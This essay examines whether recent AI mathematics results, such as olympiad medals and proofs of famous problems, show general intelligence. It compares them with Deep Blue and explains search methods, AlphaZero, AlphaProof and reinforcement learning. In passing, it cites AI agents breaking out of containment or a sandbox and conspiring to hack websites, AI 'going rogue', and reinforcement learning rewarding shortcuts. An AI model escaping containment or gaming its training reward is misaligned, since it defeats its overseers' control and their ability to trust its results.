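An olympiad gold medal becomes weaker evidence of generality as specialised systems get better at winning one. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system would win gold 80% of the time and a specialised one 8% of the time. A gold medal would then multiply the odds that a system is general by ten. If specialised systems improved until they won 40% of the time, the same medal would only double those odds. Specialised systems have in fact improved, and on the 2026 olympiad problems, Axiom Math's system did as well as the general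 assistants.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out everything else known about the system. The existence of a narrow method for reaching a result doesn't show that a given system used it, just as Deep Blue's existence didn't show that Kasparov was narrow. When a model also writes software and answers legal questions, the formula should use the probability that a model with all those other abilities would win a medal by specialised means.

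A sceptic can argue that there is still a high chance that a general model's mathematical ability is a separate, narrow skill. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including shortcuts. Even a proof in ordinary language has an exact standard of correctness, because in principle someone could translate it into Lean and check it. Training on proofs might therefore build something like an internal proof checker into a language model, which would win medals but be of little use for anything else. OpenAI's statement that it used general-purpose techniques doesn't rule this out, since a technique can look general to its designers and still work only because proofs are easy to check.

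Developers could test this by training one of two copies of a model on proofs, then comparing both copies on work unrelated to mathematics. If the trained copy did better, that would be evidence against the shortcut explanation. If it gained nothing, readers could infer very little from the medal about the model's other abilities.

The redundancy objection is weaker against the Riemann proof than against olympiad medals, because it requires an example of a specialised system that can do the same thing, and none has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus might answer that Claude combined with Lean and mathlib is a specialised system, but then the objection would depend on his argument about special resources and add nothing to it.

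### What test scores show

In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell asked whether machines taking over pure mathematics would mean they were on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's win in 1997. She leaned towards the comparison with Deep Blue. Even physics, she said, is full of questions that nobody has formulated well and that have nothing like a proof.

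Mitchell also worries more generally that a system can score well on a test without being competent. A student who has memorised a textbook solution will fail when the teacher changes the problem slightly. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reading people's faces. Mitchell described a modern counterpart, an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams but turned out not to need the diagrams to answer them.

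This doubt is harsher than the one chess raises, because Deep Blue could play chess, while Hans couldn't do arithmetic at all. It matters most for tests whose answers people already know, and much less for open problems. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so no questioner could have given Claude cues to the proof, and the problem itself provided Pfungst's second control.

Mitchell's doubts about what a success implies for other work are harder to dismiss. In an interview with Strogatz about five years earlier, she had said that AI systems couldn't transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. Asked in 2026 whether this was still true, she said she had been talking about a program for playing an Atari game. Language models learn from so much material, she said, that she no longer knows how to talk about transfer, especially in mathematics, where much of what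 people know may be in the training data. A model that succeeds in two fields may have transferred what it learned from one to the other, or it may have trained on both.

She also thinks it is close to a fallacy to infer that a system can do a job from its success on a set of the job's tasks. Her example is a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would take over radiologists' work within about five years. Ten years later, AI systems beat doctors on the benchmarks, but radiologists are in short supply because their job is much more open-ended than reading scans. The example is a good reason not to treat success on a benchmark as the ability to do a job. But the systems Hinton had in mind could only interpret images, which makes them a lot like Deep Blue. Their failure to replace radiologists is weak evidence about a model that can also read a patient's history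 and discuss the case with a surgeon.

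## The case that chess shows standards being moved

Sceptics take from Deep Blue the lesson that a task may need less intelligence than it seems to. Critics of the sceptics think they are moving their standards. In these critics' view, championship chess was a mark of intelligence until a machine could play it, and mathematics is now losing that status too. Hofstadter's prediction gives them a clear example, because he had named chess as a test and gave it up when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov.

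### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Shannon foresaw in 1950 that people might respond to a good chess program by narrowing their concept of thinking. An old adage among computer scientists defines AI as whatever machines have not done yet. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a lecture on AI in mathematics, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) notes that people usually attribute the adage to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and says the definition was comfortable because it guaranteed that AI would never arrive. People often credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with a similar complaint that nobody calls something AI any more once it works.

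Part of this is only a change in what people call "AI". People stopped using the name for route planners and spam filters as these became routine, which implies little about minds. IBM itself said that Deep Blue did not use AI. The more serious charge is that people change their view of what intelligence is because a machine has succeeded. If they did this every time, no machine could ever satisfy them, and we could learn nothing about any particular machine from their verdict on it.

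### What McDermott argued and what he granted

McDermott's article on Deep Blue, published in the New York Times three days after the match, is an early complaint of this kind. McDermott begins by recalling that a year before, when Kasparov had beaten the earlier version, he told his introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Now that he and many others had been wrong, he wrote, a lot of people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

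He agreed with their conclusion because Deep Blue was so narrow, but he disagreed with their usual argument that it searched blindly. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, and he objected that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

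McDermott thought that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does, but that whatever they do would look just as blind if it were written out as a program. A grandmaster's skill might, for example, come mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. When the right one comes to mind, observers call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, they could watch it work laboriously through the list and see how it was done. His other example was speech recognition, which then relied on a statistical technique called hidden Markov models. He thought it silly to argue that people must recognise words differently from computers because they have never heard of such models, since nobody knows by introspection how they recognise a word.

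A good explanation of the AI effect is that people can inspect a machine's method but not their own, so an ability looks less intelligent once a machine has it. They would react the same way to a machine that really was intelligent, so the feeling that a system is "only" searching, or only predicting text, is poor evidence that it lacks intelligence.

Not every sceptic in 1997 was necessarily moving the standard. McDermott's own complaint that Deep Blue was narrow remains valid despite his argument, though it applies less to later systems. A current language model that accepts images can recognise a chess piece and discuss a game, which Deep Blue could not do, though it would still need a robot to pick the piece up. Someone who dismissed Deep Blue as too narrow needs a different, or at least more detailed, reason to dismiss Claude.

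McDermott also did not think that Deep Blue signaled general machine intelligence. He did not expect any big breakthroughs soon. He wrote that computer chess had advanced through many small improvements, as had the work that led a computer at Argonne, an American national laboratory, to prove a new theorem the year before.

He also wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison in 1996 to make nearly the opposite point, that a machine can play chess without thinking. Both men accepted that the machine had reached the result in an unusual way. They disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the result or the method, which no chess match could have settled.

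### Aaronson's shell game

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) makes the accusation about much larger claims. He wrote the post in September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He recalls that twenty years earlier, he and many other computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that an AI would improve itself in a hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. They said that if anything like that were going to happen, there would be signs first, and the time to panic would be when those signs appeared. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites. Then AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

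Aaronson thinks those signs have now arrived, and he objects to a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each one by asking for another. They say that of course AI can do the latest thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something else. He adds in brackets that they did deny it and won't reconsider. As a test, he asks whether you would have agreed, if you had seen the news of the past few weeks twenty years ago, that it looked like the start of an AI Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI. He answers "absolutely", and he doesn't think anyone should be allowed to take that answer back.

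The test helps guard against hindsight, and Aaronson applies it to himself first. He says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. But his account of what sceptics believed in 2006 is a recollection, and sceptics have never all held the same view. If one person chose chess as the standard and another now asks for experimental physics, neither has moved their standard. Searle, for example, would never have accepted a chess program as a mind. The charge of moving the standard has to be shown to hold for a particular person, as Aaronson does for his younger self.

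A harder problem is that holding people to their earlier standards makes them consistent but doesn't make those standards correct, and the test would have given the wrong answer for chess itself. If Hofstadter had learned in 1979 that an IBM machine would beat the world chess champion in May 1997, he would have wrongly concluded that IBM had built a program of general intelligence. He would have known what the machine did, but not how it worked or what else it could do.

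Aaronson could reasonably reply that the sceptics he describes chose their signs nine years after Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could win at chess. They also named several signs that have little in common, and a single narrow skill is unlikely to account for both a proof about fluids and an escape from a sandbox. This makes their list a better guide than Hofstadter's single game. But it was a list of reasons to start worrying about AI, which is not quite the same as a test for AGI. An agent that breaks out of containment is a reason to worry even if there are many jobs it can't do.

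### When changing a test is fair

Hardly anyone thinks Hofstadter should have kept to his prediction and declared Deep Blue generally intelligent, so at least some changes of standard are reasonable. Probability theory helps identify which ones.

A milestone is evidence that a system is general only to the extent that a narrow system would be unlikely to achieve it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, or odds of 1 to 4. If the system then achieves something that a general system is ten times more likely to achieve than a narrow one, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%. If a general system is only 1.5 times more likely to achieve it, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Before 1997, a reasonable person could have thought that a general system was at least ten times more likely than a narrow one to play championship chess. Deep Blue's success showed that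 this estimate was far too high, because the machine was plainly narrow.

The clearest reason to change a test is a discovery about how a machine can pass it. Once engineers have shown that search, special chips and a great deal of encoded chess knowledge are enough to win at chess, a later machine's victory is little evidence of its other abilities, and people who point this out are not cheating.

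But suppose that nobody has discovered anything about the method, and the only news is that the machine has succeeded. A sceptic might still say that the task must have been easier than it looked. This can be reasonable too, within limits. Take the same person, who now can't decide whether proving a certain theorem is ten times or only 1.5 times likelier from a general system, and thinks the two equally probable. Suppose also that a general system would find a proof 40% of the time. A narrow system would then find one either 4% or about 27% of the time, depending on which view of the theorem is right. If the system finds a proof, two things should change:

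| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is general | 20% | about 39% |
| Probability that the theorem was a strong test (ten times likelier) | 50% | about 28% |

A person who trusts a test somewhat less after a machine passes it is reasoning correctly, as long as they also become more willing to believe that the machine is general. The mistake in Aaronson's shell game is making only the change that protects one's existing view.

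Small changes also add up. Five independent results, each 1.5 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one, would together raise the probability from 20% to about 65%. Someone who dismisses each result as minor and starts again from 20% every time will never get there. But the results do need to be independent. If a narrow mathematical skill explains one theorem, it may well explain the next fifty, which would then add little. Successes in fields that have little in common are harder to attribute to a narrow skill.

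Timing matters because reasons are easy to find after the event. Frank argued that machines were always going to master mathematics in response to OpenAI's October results. The argument may be right, but readers can't easily tell it from hindsight. Davis remembered finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched in 1979, and acknowledged that this memory was also hard to separate from hindsight. Someone who criticises a test and gives a reason before any machine has passed it does not face this suspicion.

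Yang-Hui He's lecture includes both a test set in advance and an explanation, perhaps a good one, given after the event. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it can't tell that it is a machine. Yang-Hui He thinks ChatGPT passed in 2022, but he puts this down to statistics. In his view, its developers had gathered enough data to fool a person and had not designed an intelligent machine.

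In 2023 he and colleagues proposed, half-jokingly, a replacement called the Birch Test, after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI system must produce, without human steering, a mathematical conjecture that is concrete enough to state and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that no major conjecture from an AI had yet passed. Because he published the conditions in advance, people can hold him to them. But the requirement that the conjecture be hard may cause trouble. He says that a discovery about knots, made with the help of Google DeepMind's AI, fails because the mathematicians involved could prove it themselves. As AI gets better at proving things, an excellent conjecture might be proved in an afternoon and fail for the same reason.

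People who maintain a test may also make it harder simply because it has stopped distinguishing between systems. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in December 2024, when the best model solved about 2% of them. Its organisers did not expect models to exceed 5% for years, but scores reached 10–25% within months. Epoch added a harder tier in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 the best models were solving about 90% of the problems in that tier. In May 2026, about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to write problems that nobody had solved.

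Issuing a harder version of a test is a fair way to raise a standard, because the old scores still count for as much as they did before. The ARC abstraction puzzles, for example, have gone through successive versions. It would be unfair to use a low score on the new problems to argue that the old scores had meant nothing.

As a further safeguard, proposers and referees graded each open problem beforehand as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. By the autumn, AI systems had solved ten of the 49, five alone and five with people. One of the ten was among the three that the referees had graded as breakthroughs. A critic can still call that problem unimportant, but would have to explain why the experts thought otherwise before anyone had solved it.

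### Uses of chess that make no claim about AGI

Many people who bring up chess are not arguing about general intelligence. Buckmaster's phrase "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" comes from a statement he released on 7 September 2026, the day before OpenAI held its press conference on Navier–Stokes. He had spent about a year on the problem with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models. Howlett, in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, explains the phrase as a reference to the change in thinking about machine intelligence after Kasparov's defeat. But Buckmaster went straight on to discuss his own profession and where it should go next. In that sense the comparison would hold even if the system could only do mathematics, because chess players had to adjust to Deep Blue and its successors, which could only play chess.

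Chess has also been used to extrapolate a trend. According to Yang-Hui He, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted in 2020 that computers had surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and inferred that they should surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but he now thinks the date was too cautious. Two points are very weak support for a trend, and Szegedy's forecast could have turned out well by luck. But Szegedy named a date years ahead, which most people on either side did not do. His forecast is also compatible with both readings of the chess precedent, because it would have come true whether machines got better at theorems through a general ability or through a third narrow one.

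In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) applies chess ratings to mathematics, in what he calls a loose analogy. A rating of 2500, typical of a grandmaster, corresponds to a new PhD, 2600 to an established researcher, 2700 to a leading expert and 2800 or more to the giants of the field. He rates the AI systems of September 2025 at about 2300, equivalent to elite school mathematics, and asks why they should not eventually pass 2800. The scale is convenient for discussing the rate of progress, but chess ratings come from results against opponents, and mathematicians don't play each other. It also covers only skill at mathematics, so a system could pass the top of the scale without becoming more general.

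In The World's *Garry Kasparov and the game of artificial intelligence* (2018), Kasparov recalled a belief, as old as the computer, that chess could be "the ultimate test for machine intelligence". Yet according to *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*, he called AlphaZero, a Google program that beats people at chess, Go and shogi, "specialized" because it works in a "closed system".

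In August 2026 the chess news site ChessBase published excerpts from a Washington Post interview with Garry Kasparov as *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). A Greek translation had appeared on 1 July in Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). The interviewer asked whether recent progress had changed the view he set out in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, that human and machine intelligence differ in kind and not just in degree. Kasparov said the previous six months had increasingly confirmed it. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess and complex calculation, proved fairly easy for machines, while things a small child does without effort, such as walking, recognising faces and grasping objects, remain very hard to automate. He said that neither he nor the people who predict superintelligence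 have a final answer to what intelligence is.

He published this view in 2017, so he didn't invent it to explain away the results of 2026. His examples are less convincing. Phones have recognised their owners' faces for years, and walking and grasping are problems for robots, whereas most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work. According to the interviewer, Kasparov had also written that people should focus less on what machines can do and more on what they still can't. That is reasonable advice for choosing a career, but as a definition of intelligence it would repeat Tesler's adage.

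By September Kasparov was using the match to make a point about policy that did not depend on whether AI systems are general. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) jokes that he was the first knowledge worker to lose a job to a machine in the AI era. He writes that AI can now do "a lot more than embarrass a Russian chess player", citing self-driving cars and early cancer detection. He wants democracies to offer a positive vision of the technology, and he thinks predictions that it will soon end the world are exaggerated and "light on specifics".

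Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a strong chess player, is more worried. In *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), a video that ChessBase posted four days after the Kasparov excerpts, he discussed how AI had handled chess and why he fears that AI could go rogue. He also fears that individuals or states will misuse technology built to cure diseases or develop new materials. A system as narrow as a chess program could be misused in this way if it were good at a harmful task.

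## How far language models search as chess engines do

Marcus called the Riemann proof an amazing use of brute force. The commentator Jim Stewartson similarly wrote in *Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had "figured out how to brute force certain math proofs" with language models. In his account, thousands of chatbots try endless combinations of existing mathematics until some sequence of steps passes every check. If that is right, these systems closely resemble Deep Blue. But chess programs changed a great deal after 1997, and the later ones are much more like language models than Deep Blue was.

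### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Deep Blue worked backwards through its tree using a method called minimax, taking the best result for itself at its own turns and the worst at its opponent's. The number of positions makes minimax slow. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks 8 plies (half-moves) ahead has 35⁸ final positions to examine, or about 2.25 trillion. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, choosing a single move would take a little over three hours.

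Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it a knight behind. It can drop B without looking at the other 34 replies, because the opponent already has an answer that makes B worse than A. The program keeps two numbers, alpha and beta, which record the result that each side can already be sure of, and it uses them to stop searching a branch once that branch can't affect the choice.

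How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always tried the best move first, it would need only one good reply to rule out each inferior move, so the factor of 35 would apply at every other ply instead of every ply. The count for 8 plies would fall to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million positions, which Deep Blue could examine in 0.015 seconds. Its typical 12-ply search would take about 18 seconds instead of more than 500 years. Real programs fall between these extremes because they cannot always identify the best move before searching.

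Even Deep Blue did not try every move, but its alpha-beta search skipped a move only when the move provably made no difference at the depth searched. Later programs gave up this guarantee. Aske Plaat, a computer scientist who worked on such programs, recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that researchers had learned since the 1950s to make sure a program tried every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search abandoned this rule. It samples some lines of play and deliberately skips others, and in Go it worked much better than minimax.

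### How AlphaZero combined learning and search

Go needed a new method because its game tree is so large. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a player has around 250 choices at each of about 150 moves, which gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a neural network that learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million examples. When this network played the moves it predicted, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an ordinary Go program. After training on more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, it won 85% of its games against Pachi. AlphaGo reached championship level only when its developers added a tree search.

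Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and started it from random play. For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and a value, the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

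Before choosing a move, AlphaZero makes many passes down the tree. As *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains, each pass follows a path to a position that the search has not yet explored, uses the network to evaluate it, and then updates the records of every position along the path. At each position s on the way down, the program takes the move a with the highest total:

Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))

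- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through this move.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of passes that have already taken the move, and N(s) is the number for all moves from that position together.
- C sets how much weight exploration gets. In the version in *Chess AI* (2021), it rises slowly as the search goes on.

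For example, suppose C is 1 and the program has made 100 passes through a position. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a network probability of 0.3 and 59 passes, so its total is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Move B has an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.2 and 9 passes, so its total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The next pass takes B, although A has the higher average, because B has had fewer passes. If four more passes leave B's average unchanged, its total drops below A's and the search goes back to A. At the end, AlphaZero plays the move with the most passes.

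The search also produces the training data. When a game ends with result z, the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity for the positions in the game:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's value v is close to the actual result. The second is small when its move probabilities p match π, the share of its passes that the search gave each move. The last term discourages extreme settings. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the next search starts from better guesses.

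In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion traditional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training had removed the need for nearly all of that search. Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robotics, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could replace such a deep search.

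AlphaZero makes "brute force" a poor description even of computer chess, but it is still open to the complaint about narrowness. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, so the network that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies AlphaZero's scheme to mathematics. A position is a list of what a proof may assume and what it still has to establish. A move is a tactic, a short piece of Lean code that advances the proof. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it, and certifies the proof when nothing remains to establish. The system loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many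 steps remain, and a tree search chooses among the tactics using a version of AlphaZero's rule.

A proof has no fixed list of possible next steps, unlike a chess position with its legal moves. In one example from Hubert and colleagues, a step defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers up to n. This step is the main idea in a standard proof that there is always a prime larger than n, and a prover has to come up with it. AlphaProof's network writes proof steps, called tactics, as text, and it generates more of them at positions that the search visits often.

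Proof search has no opponent either, but it uses something like minimax. A tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which must be proved. The search then focuses on the part that looks hardest and scores the position by that part, much as a chess program scores a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

AlphaProof trained first on about 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. For the main stage of reinforcement learning, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but they were still useful practice because the system could try to prove or disprove them.

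At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. To find the proofs, AlphaProof used reinforcement learning again, this time during the contest. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some of them easier, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them until it could solve the original. This took two to three days for each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved, one of which only five human contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one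 point below the threshold for a gold medal.

Of the systems that have won olympiad medals, AlphaProof fits the chess comparison best, since it searches a tree, its proofs can be checked with certainty, and it does only one kind of work. But AlphaZero's method alone would not have been enough, because AlphaProof's developers also needed a general language model to translate the training problems, guess the answers and write variants of problems.

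Some later provers still use tree search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle combines Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose model learned in training to call tools on its own, solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, an American university contest. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

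### How reasoning models reach an answer

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, as Kontorovich explains. Unlike a chess engine, the model has no board or set of legal moves. It can write a false statement as easily as a true one.

Kontorovich uses a calculation to show why this is a problem for mathematics. If each step of an argument is right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, a 1,000-step argument is right only about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The calculation assumes that mistakes stay in the argument. If the model rereads its work and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, each step becomes 99.9% reliable, and the chance that all 1,000 steps are right rises to about 37%.

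Reinforcement learning encourages that kind of checking. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on training these models, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the answer from the model's text, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77. The model makes many attempts at many such questions, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. Nobody has to grade the steps in between. AlphaGo's network improved through self-play in much the same way, becoming more or less likely to repeat its moves depending on whether it had won.

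Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, said that language models trained on puzzles with checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth. The result is long working, in which a model may try an approach, run into a contradiction and return to an earlier idea. This is a kind of search, but unlike a chess program, the model writes a single sequence of text, keeps no count of what it has tried, and assigns no number to an unfinished argument. Nothing makes its search systematic. The model relies on learned judgment to decide when to give up on an approach, and that judgment can be poor.

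Developers have tried to add tree search to language models. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, reported in 2025 that it had tried the kind of search AlphaZero uses without much success. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and the team found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished answers. R1 became a strong reasoning model without tree search. Other leading models may still use it, since most developers publish little about what their systems do while answering.

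Another way to use computing power is to run the same model on a problem many times in parallel, then select an answer or combine the attempts. Both OpenAI and Google used parallel computation in the 2025 contests.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on any one attempt. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If Lean checks every attempt, the model and checker together therefore have about a 99.3% chance of finding a correct proof. Without a checker, the user has 500 attempted proofs, about five of them correct, and one picked at random has only a 1% chance of being correct.

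A checker has to be very reliable to be of much use here. Suppose a system produces about five correct proofs and 500 wrong ones, and the checker accepts every correct proof but also 2% of the wrong ones. Ten wrong proofs will get through, so only a third of the accepted proofs will be right. If the checker accepts just one wrong proof in a thousand, that share rises to about 91%. When the answer is a number, a system can choose the one that comes up most often, but this works only if its mistakes don't tend to produce the same wrong answer.

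The attempts are also never fully independent, since they come from the same model and tend to share its blind spots. If the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, 500 attempts may be no more likely to succeed than five.

This arithmetic supports part of Marcus's argument. A system can succeed by using more computing power when it has a reliable checker, but the extra computation helps much less when it doesn't. However, that is true of general systems as well as narrow ones.

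### Where the comparison with chess holds

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | a chess move | a move in the game | a Lean tactic | a token of text |
| Source of possible steps | the rules | the rules, with a network to rank the moves | a network trained on code and mathematics | a network trained on text of many kinds |
| Judgement of unfinished work | a hand-built formula | a trained network | a trained network | the model's own working |
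| Test of success | the rules | the rules | Lean | known answers, program tests, graders or Lean |
| Same weights used for other subjects | no | no | no | yes |

All four systems use heavy computation and choose among many possibilities, and the last three also learn from a referee's verdicts. Stewartson's description is wrong about how the possibilities arise. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with 100 sensible-looking options, and only one sequence works. There are 10⁴⁰ sequences, far too many for any machine to try. But a model that picks the right option 80% of the time would complete the proof on about 1% of its attempts, so 500 attempts would almost certainly be enough. Repeated attempts help only because the model's guesses are already very good.

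In August 2026, speed alone evidently didn't make language models better than people at all of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that models work much faster than people, and that there would be many more results if they were also better at every aspect of mathematics. He added that they were finding proofs of difficult statements, not just counterexamples. He expected his description to become outdated quickly, and by October OpenAI had released results on 372 problems.

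Later systems dropped Deep Blue's distinctive features one at a time. AlphaZero had no hand-built evaluation, while AlphaProof also worked without a fixed list of moves and took some of its knowledge from text. Reasoning models brought the change in the last row of the table, where one set of weights serves many subjects. Better search would not have enabled AlphaProof to draft a letter. This difference matters more to the chess precedent than whether a system searches a tree, because the precedent depends on narrowness.

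### What research on games led to

Stuart Russell's remark that Deep Blue had essentially no impact on applied AI is largely right. AlphaZero did not use Deep Blue's chips, its evaluation function or alpha-beta pruning. Silver and colleagues wrote that traditional chess programs could not be adapted to other problems "without significant human effort". Researchers working on other kinds of search did borrow techniques from alpha-beta, often without knowing where they came from, but the effect was not revolutionary.

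Research on games in general has had much wider uses. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both combine a search function with an evaluation function, a design Plaat traces to Alan Turing's work on chess in the early 1950s. Monte Carlo tree search was developed in Go programs. AlphaProof's search and training loop come from AlphaZero, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Dean lists improvements of 5% to 30% in chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting from versions of the AlphaGo method that DeepMind adapted to each problem.

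There is disagreement over which systems descend from AlphaGo. Hassabis includes AlphaEvolve, which searches computer code for better algorithms, and presents AlphaFold as part of the same line of work. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, doesn't think either system took its ideas from AlphaGo, despite their names. Dean's view seems safer to rely on, since a company writing an anniversary article has every reason to describe AlphaGo's influence broadly.

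There is weaker evidence that reasoning models derive from game programs. Hassabis writes that Gemini Deep Think won its 2025 gold with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't say which. The training of reasoning models does resemble AlphaGo's self-play. However, Dean calls the method behind that self-play basic and says that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces, so both may draw on earlier work in reinforcement learning. There is also a link through people, since Noam Brown and Alexander Wei worked on game programs before they worked on OpenAI's olympiad model.

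So the claim that chess research led nowhere is true of Deep Blue but not of its field, which produced methods that later systems use. This doesn't tell us whether those systems are general, since a method first used in a narrow program can later be used to train a broad one.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to do things it could not do before or mainly makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

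In the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities. They gave models the same problems before and after this training and counted how many each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often solved more when allowed many. The team concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

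The repeated-attempts calculation shows how this can happen. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 1% to 80%, the advantage almost vanishes over 500 attempts, because the untrained model has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once. If training also makes the attempts more alike, the model may stop trying the unusual approach that would have worked once in a few hundred attempts.

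A group at the chip company Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two studies' results are compatible if short training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and long training adds new abilities. However, neither study tested models as large as those that developers sell.

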